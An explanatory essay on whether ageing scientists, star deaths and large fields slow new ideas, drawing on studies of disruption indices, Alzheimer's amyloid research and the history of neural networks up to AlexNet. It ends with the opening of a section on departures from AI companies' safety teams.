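Deaths and emigrations remove scientists abruptly, but most turnover in science is gradual, as older researchers retire and younger ones take their posts. Planck's remark was about this gradual turnover. If he was right, older scientists should accept new theories later than younger ones, and fields with ageing members should take up new ideas more slowly. A very large field might also resist new ideas for reasons unrelated to age.

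### Tests of Planck's principle

Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, tested the claim using the reception of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Age explained less than 10 percent of the variation in when 67 British scientists accepted that species evolve.

A factor that explains 10 percent of the variation can still make a substantial difference. Its correlation with the outcome is about 0.32, since 0.32 squared is about 0.10. If half of a group is young and half of the whole group accepts a theory, a correlation of 0.32 means that 66 percent of the young and 34 percent of the old accept it. The 10 percent is an upper limit, so age may have had some effect, but most of the disagreement about evolution must have had other causes.

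In geology, the pattern was reversed for a time. Messeri (1988), in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, found that older geologists were among the early adopters of plate tectonics, the theory that the continents ride on moving plates. One plausible reason is that geologists with secure posts risked less by backing a theory that might fail.

Both results are compatible with the finding that outsiders enter a subfield after its star dies. Tests of Planck's principle measure when each scientist accepted a theory, and they give every scientist equal weight. If five scientists in a hundred hold out and their ages vary widely, age will predict almost nothing. But if one of the five is the person newcomers least want to argue with, that person's refusal could matter more than the other four combined. Both tests also concern scientific revolutions, whereas the 452 life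 scientists were doing normal science.

*Social Effects in Science Modelling Agents for a Better Scientific Practice* (Martins, 2009) uses a computer simulation to work out when retirements would help a better theory win. Each simulated scientist has four neighbours and prefers one of two theories, weakly or strongly. Whenever scientists see a neighbour's choice, their opinion moves one step towards it, so those surrounded by agreement become very hard to convert. Some scientists also do experiments, which always favour the better theory. These scientists learn from an experiment with probability ρ and from a neighbour the rest of the time.

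Take an experimenter with one neighbour who supports the better theory and three who oppose it. The average movement towards the better theory at each step is

ρ + (1 − ρ) × (1 − 3)/4 = (3ρ − 1)/2

which is positive only if ρ is above one third. Martins started the simulations with 1 percent of scientists supporting the better theory. When ρ was below about a third, the better theory never took over, even with scientists dying and being replaced. Above that, replacement helped.

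Newcomers in this model choose a theory in proportion to its current support, so at first nearly all of them choose the old, wrong one. Replacing long-serving scientists helps only because the newcomers' opinions are still weak enough for an experiment to change. This is a more careful version of Planck's point about the new generation, but Martins built the stubbornness of long-serving scientists into the model, so the simulation can't show that real ones are stubborn. Every simulated scientist also has the same influence, so the model doesn't include stars.

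### Twelve and a half million careers

An article in *Science* brought the question back into the news in May 2026. In *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, Cui, Lin and colleagues studied 12.5 million scientists who published at least three works between 1960 and 2020. They measured age as years since a scientist's first publication.

*New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study that distinguished two kinds of creativity. A novel paper combines earlier work that nobody had connected before, and a disruptive paper replaces earlier work, so that people stop citing that work. The study found that scientists' papers became more novel and less disruptive over their careers. Lingfei Wu, one of the researchers, told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that older people are "just creative differently" and recombine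 things because they know more of them.

Scientists also cited older work as they aged, with the average age of their references rising by about one month for every year of their career. An earlier version of the study, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), put the average at eight years for beginners and twelve years for people four decades into their careers. Mathematicians cited the oldest work and computer scientists the newest.

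The typical scientist's references age by one month a year, while those of a scientist who stopped reading and kept citing the same papers would age by twelve. By that standard, the typical scientist falls only slightly behind the field. Cui and colleagues call this the nostalgia effect. Better evidence for nostalgia seems to be that scientists' most-cited reference typically came out two years before their own first paper. But this is partly because scientists have had more chances to cite older papers. A paper they have known since graduate school could appear in every reference list of a forty-year career.

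Older scientists seem to pass on their habit of citing older work. Pittwire reports that Wu and colleagues looked at citations within research groups and compared preprints, the versions that scientists post before peer review, with the published articles. They found that senior colleagues and reviewers pushed younger authors towards older references. This is the study's most direct evidence that older scientists influence what others do. It is harder to tell whether the influence is harmful, since a reviewer who asks for an older reference may be defending a favourite paper or may have noticed that the author is claiming somebody else's result.

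In the 2022 version, Cui and colleagues also used a language model to sort 236 million citations by purpose. They found that authors were more likely to criticise the work of people younger than themselves, and that the share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 percent over thirty years of a career. They concluded that ageing scientists "actively defend" against new ideas. But they had counted any citation that compared or contrasted two pieces of work as critical, and comparing one's method with a newer one is ordinary good practice. For the later study, they had 20,000 citing sentences labelled by hand, counting a citation as critical only if the sentence challenged or questioned the cited work or took a different view. Two senior scientists checked a sample of 100 labels and put the accuracy at 89 percent.

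In the 2022 version, Cui and colleagues report that new topics appeared more slowly in fields where a larger share of scientists had been publishing for twenty years or more. Fields usually aged before they slowed down, which fits the idea that older scientists hold a field back. This could also happen if a field had solved its best problems and students noticed and stayed away before new topics became scarce. The researchers say they cannot identify causes.

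### How the disruption index works

The claim that older scientists disrupt less depends on one measure, the disruption index, also called the CD index. To score a paper, one sorts the later papers into three groups:

- n_I is the number that cite the paper and none of its references.
- n_J is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_K is the number that cite at least one of its references and not the paper itself.

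*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) gives the formula:

D = (n_I − n_J) / (n_I + n_J + n_K)

Suppose that 60 later papers cite an article but none of its references, 20 cite the article and at least one of its references, and 120 cite only the references. Then D = (60 − 20)/200 = 0.2. The index runs from −1, when all the later papers cite both the article and its references, to 1, when they all cite the article but none of its references. The idea is that readers of a real breakthrough no longer need the work that came before it.

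Cui and colleagues followed 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted at least forty years. In every field, the chance that a paper was among the most disruptive 10 percent fell sharply as the scientist's career went on.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index captures a change in citing habits, which can have many causes. Their simplest example is an article cited by only three later papers. Two cite the article without its references, one cites both, and no other paper cites the references, so D = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Few people would call that article a breakthrough, yet it scores higher than the invented one above, which has 80 citations.

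The formula also makes the two main findings about age less independent than they look. If older scientists cite well-known classics, many later papers will cite those classics too, whether or not they cite the scientist's own article. That raises n_J and n_K and pulls the score towards zero or below it. A young scientist could publish an equally original paper that cites recent, little-known work and score higher. So some of the decline in disruption may just reflect the ageing of references.

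### Iraq, Nigeria and missing references

Cui and colleagues also compared countries and reported that those with younger scientists, such as China and India, tended to produce more disruptive work than the United States or the United Kingdom. Larrègue and Gingras redrew Cui and colleagues' graph from the same data and labelled the countries the original had left unnamed.

| Country | Articles with a positive disruption score | Average career age of authors |
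|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 57.5% | 5.2 years |
| Nigeria | 56% | 5.5 years |
| India (26th) | 34.3% | |
| China (66th) | 26.9% | 5.4 years |

Iraq and Nigeria had the highest disruption scores. Their scientists were about as young as China's, but their scores were twice as high, so youth can't explain the difference. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded systems cite differently, or replace international references with local ones. They support the first suggestion with a correlation of about −0.2 between a country's disruption score and the size of its scientific workforce. This correlation is weak and on its own would explain only about 4 percent of the variation in scores between countries.

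Incomplete data may be a better explanation. Larrègue and Gingras mention, in another context, that OpenAlex, the database behind the study, leaves out references to works it does not hold. If an Iraqi article cites ten local papers that are missing from the database, later citations to those papers are not counted, and the article's score goes up. An article with no recorded references has n_J and n_K equal to zero, so a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. Researchers have debated how much this problem explains the apparent long-term decline of disruption across science, and *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) argues that the decline is real despite it. The problem also affects comparisons within a career, because a scientist's first papers are decades older than the last ones and databases tend to record old reference lists less completely. Ranking papers only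 against others from the same year would correct much of this distortion.

The table is strong evidence against using the index to compare countries. It is weaker evidence against the finding about age, because following the same people over time removes many of the differences between Iraq and the United States. But this method doesn't show what the index measures when it falls.

James Evans, the senior member of the *Science* team, gives part of an answer in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025). The study found that in about 74 percent of the citations that count as disruptive, the citing paper mentions the cited paper but neither its references nor any later paper that builds on it. Fang and Evans call these generalising citations. For example, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, briefly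 cited an earlier technique called layer normalisation because the transformer needed it as a component. It did not discuss the research around that technique or overturn anything. Generalising citations go disproportionately to tools, software, datasets and reviews.

Fang and Evans also built a measure of foundational work, based on how often people cite a paper alongside the later work that extends it. It identified Nobel Prize-winning papers better than the disruption index did. In at least one version of their re-test of the ageing result, foundational work also declined with age. This gives the *Science* finding some support from a better measure, although the disruption index is still not enough to justify the phrase "less disruptive" in the headlines.

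Irving, in *Younger Scientists Are More Innovative, Study Finds*, describes research that points in the same direction using a different measure: the impact of biomedical scientists' papers fell by between a half and two thirds over their careers. So it is fairly likely that scientists' work changes in some way with age, but much less clear that the change is a growing resistance to new ideas.

### The end of mandatory retirement

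American universities could make professors retire at 70 until the end of 1993, when a temporary exemption from the law against age discrimination expired as scheduled. (Steimer, like Larrègue and Gingras, calls the change a Supreme Court ruling.) Cui and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment. They compared the age of the references in American and British papers before and after 1994 and concluded that the end of mandatory retirement had caused American scientists to cite older work.

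Larrègue and Gingras point out that the estimates are statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999, and that even then the difference is about 0.3 years. Their extended series shows that references had been getting older in both countries since long before 1994, with no visible break in that year. In the Web of Science, another large database, the average age of references from 1995 to 2024 is 10 years for the United States and 9.9 for the United Kingdom.

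Some of these points are stronger than others. One would expect a delayed effect, because only professors who turned 70 after the rule ended could stay on, and their numbers would grow slowly. The absence of significant differences before 1994 also supports Cui and colleagues, since the parallel trends assumption requires it. Larrègue and Gingras stress the 0.97 correlation between the American and British series, but two series that both rise for decades will correlate strongly even if a small gap opens between them.

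The Web of Science figures are more damaging. The gap nearly disappears there, so it may come from how OpenAlex collects references. Even in the OpenAlex data, the two countries begin to diverge around 1989, five years too early. The comparison also covers only the age of references, so it doesn't show that compulsory retirement would produce more new ideas. France, Germany and Switzerland all make professors retire, and none of them scores higher on disruption than the United States. Larrègue and Gingras can't rely much on that result because they reject the disruption index, but it is a problem for anyone who accepts the index.

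The retirement evidence is therefore too weak to support a policy. It also fits poorly with the evidence from deaths in the life sciences, where losing a star aged 61 or over made almost no difference to how much outsiders published. Most of the professors who stayed on because of the new rule were also in this age group, as they were at least 70.

### Scientists who keep changing fields

If age itself made scientists less original, it should do so whether they stayed in one area or kept changing areas. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) compared these two groups. Lin and Wu had also worked on the *Science* article.

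They described each career by how quickly the number of fields F grew with the number of papers N:

F ∼ N^β

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who also worked in computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72. Going from 10 papers to 100 at that rate multiplies the number of fields by 10^0.72, or about five. For Giovanni Abbiendi, a physicist with a β of 0.23, the same increase multiplies the number of fields by only 1.7. Unlike a simple count of fields, β doesn't automatically rise as people publish more.

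Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the quarter with the highest β (generalists) were more likely than the quarter with the lowest (specialists) to write very disruptive papers at every career stage. Late in their careers, generalists were about as disruptive as specialists were at the start of theirs. Lin and colleagues say that scientists who move across fields sustain their innovation while specialists decline, but their graph shows that disruption fell with age in all the groups, including generalists.

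They also published fewer papers, which is a disadvantage in a system that rewards output. And the comparison can't show that moving keeps people original. Lin and colleagues calculated β from the whole career, so people who went on having unusual ideas may have found it easier to move. The index might also be biased in their favour, since newcomers to a field are less likely to cite the references everyone else in it cites.

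Even so, the result helps to explain who enters a subfield after its star dies. Most of the newcomers were already established in another subject, and a scientist who keeps changing fields is repeatedly a newcomer of this kind. This suggests that distance from a field's standard literature may explain some of the openness to new ideas that Planck attributed to youth. Consistent with this, Cui and colleagues found in their 2022 study that scientists cited newer work if they had moved to another institution, taken up new topics or written with younger people.

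### Disruption that lasts

In October 2026, another study examined how long disruption lasts. Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) presents it as a challenge to the idea that scientists become less innovative with age. The fullest account is a Chinese news article, 王 (2026), *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*. The researchers studied about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than forty years. They used the usual disruption index to identify highly disruptive papers, then checked whether later work had displaced those papers in turn.

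Highly disruptive papers again became rarer later in careers, but the chance of writing one that nobody had displaced rose from about 1 percent at the start of a career to about 2.2 percent after forty years. On this measure, young scientists' work is more disruptive but is also displaced more often.

The researchers suggest that senior scientists' papers may stay in use for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the ideas, because senior scientists find it easier to attract citations, press coverage and grants. If so, the lasting influence of their papers partly reflects their eminence, and a better idea from someone less well known might have taken longer to displace them. Sam Arts of KU Leuven also warned that a paper can survive in the citation network without its ideas having any lasting influence. Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University in Hungary pointed out that nobody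 studying this area can tell from a list of authors whose idea a paper contains, because a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior one to co-author it.

### Large fields

An idea can become entrenched without any particular person defending it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this happens when a field publishes too many papers. Readers and referees who can't keep up rely on the papers everybody already knows, and new ideas arrive too fast for any of them to hold attention long enough to build a following. As a result, the most-cited papers remain the most cited.

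Chu and Evans tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Electrical and electronic engineering shows the pattern:

| Papers published in the field per year | Share of citations going to the top 0.1 percent of papers | Share going to the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| About 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% |
| About 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's fifty most-cited papers in one year with the ranking a year later, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. They estimate a correlation of about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In large fields, new papers rarely became highly cited, and those that did so got there quickly rather than by gradually gaining readers.

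Fields grow as they get older, so the effects of size are hard to separate from those of age. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider the possibility that a young field tries many approaches, settles on one that works, and grows as a result. Its list of classics would then be stable because the classics are good. They accept that their analysis cannot rule this out. They also report that papers in large fields are less disruptive, but they measure disruption with the same index as the work on ageing, so the finding has the same problems.

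The theory is close to Collins's idea of attention space, but in Collins's version a new position can rise when an old one loses its followers. The theory implies that in a field of 100,000 papers a year, a classic can stay widely cited after its author dies, so one scientist's departure should hardly change what people cite.

This need not contradict the life-science result, because the two studies cover fields of very different sizes. The subfields around the papers of a star scientist who died contained about 76 papers each, accumulated over many years. A newcomer can influence a subfield that small without changing the canon of biomedicine. So a death may open a narrow subject to newcomers without changing the assumptions of the surrounding field.

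### Amyloid and heart stem cells

Alzheimer's research is the usual example of an entrenched idea. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in *Science* in 1992, the disease begins when fragments of a protein called amyloid-beta build up in the brain. Drug companies spent decades on treatments that block or remove amyloid, and most of them failed. For *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure for decades* (2019), the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists, who said believers in the hypothesis had kept rival ideas out of leading journals, grants and conferences. These critics describe a large group of people who reviewed one another's work and agreed about what mattered, rather than a single dominant scientist.

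Their testimony is good evidence that alternatives had a hard time, but people whose grant applications failed are not neutral judges of why. In 2024 *Nature* retracted an influential 2006 paper on one form of amyloid because of manipulated images. The amyloid hypothesis never depended on that paper, although many commentators thought the retraction undermined it. Much of the support for the hypothesis comes from families with inherited mutations that increase the production of harmful amyloid and cause the disease early in life.

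Meanwhile, drugs that remove amyloid had begun to work a little. Van Dyck and colleagues (2023), in *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, gave 1,795 people either the antibody lecanemab or a placebo. After 18 months, those on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, 27 percent less than the 1.66 points for those on the placebo. The United States fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and a similar drug, donanemab, in 2024. At least one quite different approach has also had a large test. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, had failed to slow Alzheimer's in two trials.

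So the field was probably right that amyloid plays some part in the disease, but it may still have spent too much on amyloid research. A benefit of less than half a point doesn't show how the money should have been divided, and nobody knows what the neglected ideas would have produced with better funding. Even after thirty years, it is hard to tell whether the field was entrenched or had good reason to persist.

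Research on regenerating the heart with stem cells is a clearer case of error, and it did have a star, Piero Anversa. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* describes how he and his collaborators reported that stem cells could repair heart muscle after a heart attack. They sat on the editorial boards of leading heart journals and on NIH grant panels, and Anversa reviewed more papers for *Circulation Research* than anyone else. Hardly any of the 452 dead stars had this kind of direct control. Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, journals retracted more than 30 papers, and Harvard forced Anversa out. The collapse also hurt researchers studying heart repair by sounder methods.

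This field lost its leader because his results had failed, so its later decline is weak evidence of what happens when a leader merely leaves. The same study shows that funding responds slowly when an idea falls out of favour. Among thousands of biomedical subfields whose citations suddenly collapsed, more than 80 percent afterwards produced papers that acknowledged new grants. Funding had usually peaked before the collapse, and it then fell much more slowly than it had risen.

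## Neural networks: a champion's death in 1971 and a change of method in 2012

Neural networks were a minority approach to artificial intelligence for decades before they became the dominant one. Two events in their history differ from the deaths of the 452 life scientists. The best-known champion of neural networks died in 1971, when the approach was already out of favour. After 2012, a change of method made much of the established researchers' expertise less valuable while they were still working.

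### The perceptron and its limits

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. It learns from examples by adjusting those strengths and needs no rules written by a programmer. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early one, the perceptron, in 1957. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded the project and announced it with him at a 1958 press conference. The rival approach, symbolic AI, relied on explicit rules and symbols that a digital computer could process. Two of its advocates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published a mathematical critique, *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

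The simplest example of what they criticised is a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit switches on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the connections and θ is a threshold. With both strengths at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit switches on only when both inputs are 1. But no choice of numbers makes it switch on for one input or the other and stay off for both. To respond to each input alone, w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ, and to stay off when there is no input, θ can't be negative. The two strengths together then also exceed θ, so the unit switches on when both inputs are 1.

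An extra layer of units between input and output solves this problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train one. Researchers knew this years before 1969. Olazaran (1991) shows in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that a review published in 1961 used the same example, and that Rosenblatt's own 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the inner connections. Minsky and Papert gave proofs of some of these known weaknesses. They had no proof about networks with more layers, only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks would be sterile.

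### What the death contributed

Rosenblatt died on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday, after going overboard from his sloop in Chesapeake Bay. Pamela McCorduck wrote in an early history of AI that his death "seemed to rob the effort of its energy to continue". In *Perceptron*, Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) quote the remark and think McCorduck had adopted the symbolic camp's low opinion of him. The timing also makes her claim doubtful, because most of the effort had stopped several years before he died.

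Two main groups besides Rosenblatt's at Cornell worked on neural networks, and both gave them up without anyone having died. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on by the mid-1960s to antennas and signal filters, where its learning methods worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966 and took up robotics, using symbolic methods.

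Rosenblatt's funding was running out too. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, told Olazaran that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out. American science funding had been growing more slowly since about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget restricted the Pentagon to research with direct military relevance. At Rosenblatt's memorial, the head of biology at Cornell recalled grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year that had "melted like summer snow". That amount is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures unless it included grants for Rosenblatt's other projects, but both men describe a shortage of money that began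 before Rosenblatt's death.

The critique's influence is harder to date, partly because Minsky and Papert gave different accounts of it, each convenient at the time. In 1981 Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that the book "put a stop to those". By 1988, when neural networks were back in fashion, he and Papert argued that work had already slowed for lack of new results before the book appeared. Olazaran's evidence supports the later account of the book's effect, but the critics may still have contributed to the slowdown. Minsky had been making many of the same arguments since the late 1950s, and early neural network researchers told Olazaran that these arguments had done damage by the mid-1960s.

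Olazaran puts most weight on the rise of symbolic AI. Its main centres had the best access to computers, and digital computers were improving quickly while the analog hardware of the early neural networks fell behind. People then took a proof about the limits of single-layer perceptrons to apply to all neural networks. In a later journal article, Olazaran again attributes this reading to symbolic AI's growing institutions and control of resources.

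His account needs some correction, because he works in a school of sociology that treats technical superiority as the result of a controversy and never as its cause. That assumption rules out in advance the obvious explanation that perceptrons lost because they didn't work well enough, though his own chapter on the training problem is good evidence for it. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, also thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

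Rosenblatt's death therefore came too late to have caused the decline, though it may have delayed a recovery. Unlike the other two groups, he had not given up. He was still working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, whose hardware filled a large room. His colleague David Block had answered Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review, arguing that they had treated a temporary stage of the research as its final form and that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". In the 1970s a few people, such as Stephen Grossberg, carried on alone, but Olazaran thinks they were too isolated to form a rival position.

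Rosenblatt might have brought them together. But he was also dividing his time among other projects, including a search for planets around other stars and an attempt to transfer memories between rats by injecting brain extracts. Dobson and Mosteirin write that by 1971 his peers regarded almost all his work as a failure. He was probably the person best placed to lead an early comeback, but his chances don't look very good.

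### Dominant and minority champions

The life scientists who died had mostly worked on questions that other people also wanted to study and that funders already supported. The questions and much of the money remained after their deaths. In 1971, the obstacle for outsiders to neural networks was instead that symbolic AI had the money, the computers and the prestige, and Rosenblatt's death did not change that. Fear of competing with him had probably kept few people out of the subject.

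The champion of a minority approach may be the only person who can do jobs such as persuading a funder, answering critics or supervising students nobody else would take. A dominant approach has many people who can do them. This fits Collins's point that a position needs pupils to outlive its founder.

The number of collaborators the champion had also matters. In the invented example below, collaborators publish a fifth less after the champion dies, about the same drop as in the life sciences.

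| Papers per year (invented figures) | Dominant approach | Minority approach |
|---|---|---|
| By the champion's collaborators | 10 | 6 |
| By everyone else | 90 | 4 |
| Lost after the death | 2 | 1.2 |
| Rise among everyone else needed to make up the loss | 2.2% | 30% |

A rise of 8.6 percent among non-collaborators, as in the life sciences, would more than make up for the loss in the dominant approach. The same rise would replace less than a third of the loss in the minority approach, even if newcomers were just as keen to enter it.

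So the death of a minority approach's champion may close a direction of research, even though the death of a dominant approach's leader may open one. There is one hint of this in the life-science data, where the number of papers by non-collaborators hardly rose after the deaths of the less well-funded stars. But those stars were eminent and mostly had secure places in academic medicine, so they are poor comparisons for Rosenblatt.

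One case can't establish the distinction, especially since perceptron research was already shrinking when Rosenblatt died. Testing it would require comparing many minority approaches, and the studies of scientists' deaths did not sort their cases this way.

### Researchers before and after AlexNet

Neural networks returned in the 1980s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams found a practical way, called back-propagation, to train the inner layers. Dobson and Mosteirin trace the method to an idea in Rosenblatt's 1962 book. Yann LeCun's networks later read zip codes for the US Postal Service. Still, most machine-learning researchers preferred other statistical methods, and many thought that using networks with many layers, now called deep learning, needed too much computing power and lacked a good theory.

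This changed after December 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton presented AlexNet, a deep network that made far fewer errors than its rivals on a standard image-recognition test. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 researchers already in the field, all of whom had published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine-learning conferences of that decade. They tracked these researchers' papers at the two conferences until 2022.

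For each researcher and year, they measured persistence, meaning how closely the new papers resembled the person's own earlier ones:

1. They collected the titles and abstracts of the year's papers and of all the researcher's earlier papers at the two conferences.
2. They drew a random sample from the larger set so that both sets had the same number of papers.
3. They used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn the texts into lists of numbers, and calculated how similar the two sets were.
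4. They repeated this 1,000 times with new samples and took the average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The average score was about 41. A researcher who began using deep learning on the same problem would count as having moved away from earlier work. But a high score is an imperfect sign of loyalty to the old methods, because someone who had worked on neural networks since the 1990s and carried on would also count as persistent. Bao and colleagues found that researchers whose earlier work was already closer to deep learning published more after the change and were, if anything, slightly more persistent.

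The main regression, in simplified form, is

yᵢₜ = β₁Pᵢₜ + β₂(Pᵢₜ × POSTₜ) + controls + αᵢ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Pᵢₜ is researcher i's persistence in year t, and POSTₜ is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The terms αᵢ and γₜ adjust for the individual and the year, and εᵢₜ is the error term. The controls cover the researcher's results in the previous year and the number, standing and familiarity of co-authors. The outcome y is either the researcher's number of papers that year or those papers' average citation rank, from 0 to 100, among papers from the same conference and year.

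For citations, β₂ is −0.177, so after 2012 ten more points of persistence were associated with a citation rank about 1.8 points lower. This difference is modest, and the whole model explains only about 3 percent of the variation in citation rank that it is meant to explain. Ten more points of persistence were also associated with about 0.28 more papers a year after 2012, but the link with output was nearly as strong before 2013.

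The link between persistence and output may partly come from the measure. If a researcher has one new paper, it is compared with one earlier paper, drawn at random, which may be on a different subject. With five new papers and five old ones, the researcher's usual subjects are more likely to appear in both sets. Persistence could therefore look higher in productive years even if the researcher's interests had not changed. Bao and colleagues obtained similar results with a topic-based measure that needs no sampling, but larger sets of papers might look more alike on that measure too.

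### Who adapted slowly

Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful researchers, and those in large, long-standing teams, adapted more slowly. "Successful" here mostly means prolific. One additional paper in the previous year was associated with 3.2 more points of persistence, while moving from the bottom of the citation ranking to the top was associated with only 1.5 more. Working with highly cited co-authors made no clear difference.

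This is weaker evidence about eminent people than it sounds. The regression compares researchers with themselves in other years and doesn't directly compare stars with everyone else. It shows that people changed direction less after a productive year. It also pools all twenty years, so the pattern may be a general habit of researchers that has little to do with deep learning.

Reluctance to change may also have been sensible. The people who changed least received less attention per paper, but they wrote enough additional papers to make up for it. When Bao and colleagues multiplied each person's number of papers by their average citation rank, the product still tended to be higher for those who changed less.

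### The estimates by year

Bao and colleagues also ran an event study, estimating the link between persistence and citations separately for each year. The table converts their estimates to the change in citation rank associated with ten more points of persistence, relative to that in 2012.

| Year | Difference in citation rank | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2014 | +0.5 | 0.4 |
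| 2015 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2016 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2017 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2018 | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | −1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2020 | −1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2021 | −2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | −2.8 | 2.5 |

The penalty changed little for three years, then grew unevenly over the rest of the decade. Only the 2022 estimate is clear on its own. A gradual change makes sense if deep learning took several years to spread from images to other problems, but it also makes the result harder to attribute to AlexNet rather than to something later.

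The estimates for the years before 2012 show no clear trend, which is reassuring, but they are very imprecise. Most are a little above zero, meaning that persistence went with slightly better citations in those years than in 2012. The yearly estimates from 2013 onwards average −1.1. The main estimate is larger, at −1.8, because it compares those later years with the whole earlier decade rather than with 2012 alone.

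### Why this isn't a measured causal effect

Bao and colleagues say that none of their additional designs identifies a causal effect. Deep learning reached the whole field, so they had no unaffected group like the one in the life-science study. Researchers also chose how far to move, and those whose skills best suited deep learning may have moved furthest. Among 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year than their counterparts. Their citation rank was about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

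Bao and colleagues partly ruled out some simpler explanations. If persistent people had merely been stuck on unpopular topics, the penalty should vanish when each paper is ranked only against others on the same topic, but it shrank by about a fifth. Many researchers also disappeared from the two conferences, and the yearly number in the data fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Part of this fall comes from how the sample was chosen, because everyone in it had to have published by 2012. When Bao and colleagues put the missing people back and assumed they would have performed as before, the penalty became slightly larger. It disappeared when they assumed instead that the missing people had no impact at all, which they point out is an extreme assumption.

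### Openings without exits

Bao and colleagues use these results to argue that a field can open up without anyone leaving it. Leading researchers owe part of their advantage to skill with current methods. When a better method arrives, that skill loses value, and conferences begin to favour work that uses the new method. Many leaders continue as before because they can still publish this way, but their papers attract less attention. Researchers with less invested in the old methods have less to lose by switching and can gain the attention that the leaders lose.

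The conferences changed in the way this argument requires. Bao and colleagues compared the subjects of ICML and NeurIPS papers with those at ICLR, a conference that LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded in 2013 for deep learning, and found that the three became steadily more alike. The citation results also fit the argument. But the study can't show that outsiders entered, because everyone in the sample had already published at one of the two older conferences. It also doesn't show lower-status researchers overtaking the leaders, since earlier citations hardly predicted who would adapt. The mechanism is plausible, and the study is suggestive evidence for part of it.

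It would also differ from the effect of a star's death on a subfield. A death removes one person's influence but leaves everyone else's expertise as useful as before, while a new method can devalue the skills of a whole generation at once, including those of the star's allies, who might otherwise have kept control of grants and journals. To do this, the new method probably has to be visibly better. AlexNet could be compared with other methods on a standard test, and Bao and colleagues warn that deep learning was unusual in how quickly it spread and how much industry pushed it.

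Some of the main beneficiaries had already been working on neural networks before 2012. Hinton and LeCun had done so for decades, and many of ICLR's founders were already central figures at the older conferences. The opening after 2012 depended on people who had continued with a minority approach when changing subject would have been easier. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that citations at leading conferences may undervalue such persistence. If the few people still working on neural networks in the 1990s had died or moved on, someone else might eventually have arrived at the same methods as computers became faster, but probably later.

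## Departures from the safety teams of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several prominent alignment researchers have left their employers. Unlike Rosenblatt, they could continue their work elsewhere, so their leaving was a loss to the companies but not necessarily to the field. The largest case is the Superalignment team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The team lost both its leaders in May 2024, ten months after OpenAI announced it.

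### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, who had helped create AlexNet, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

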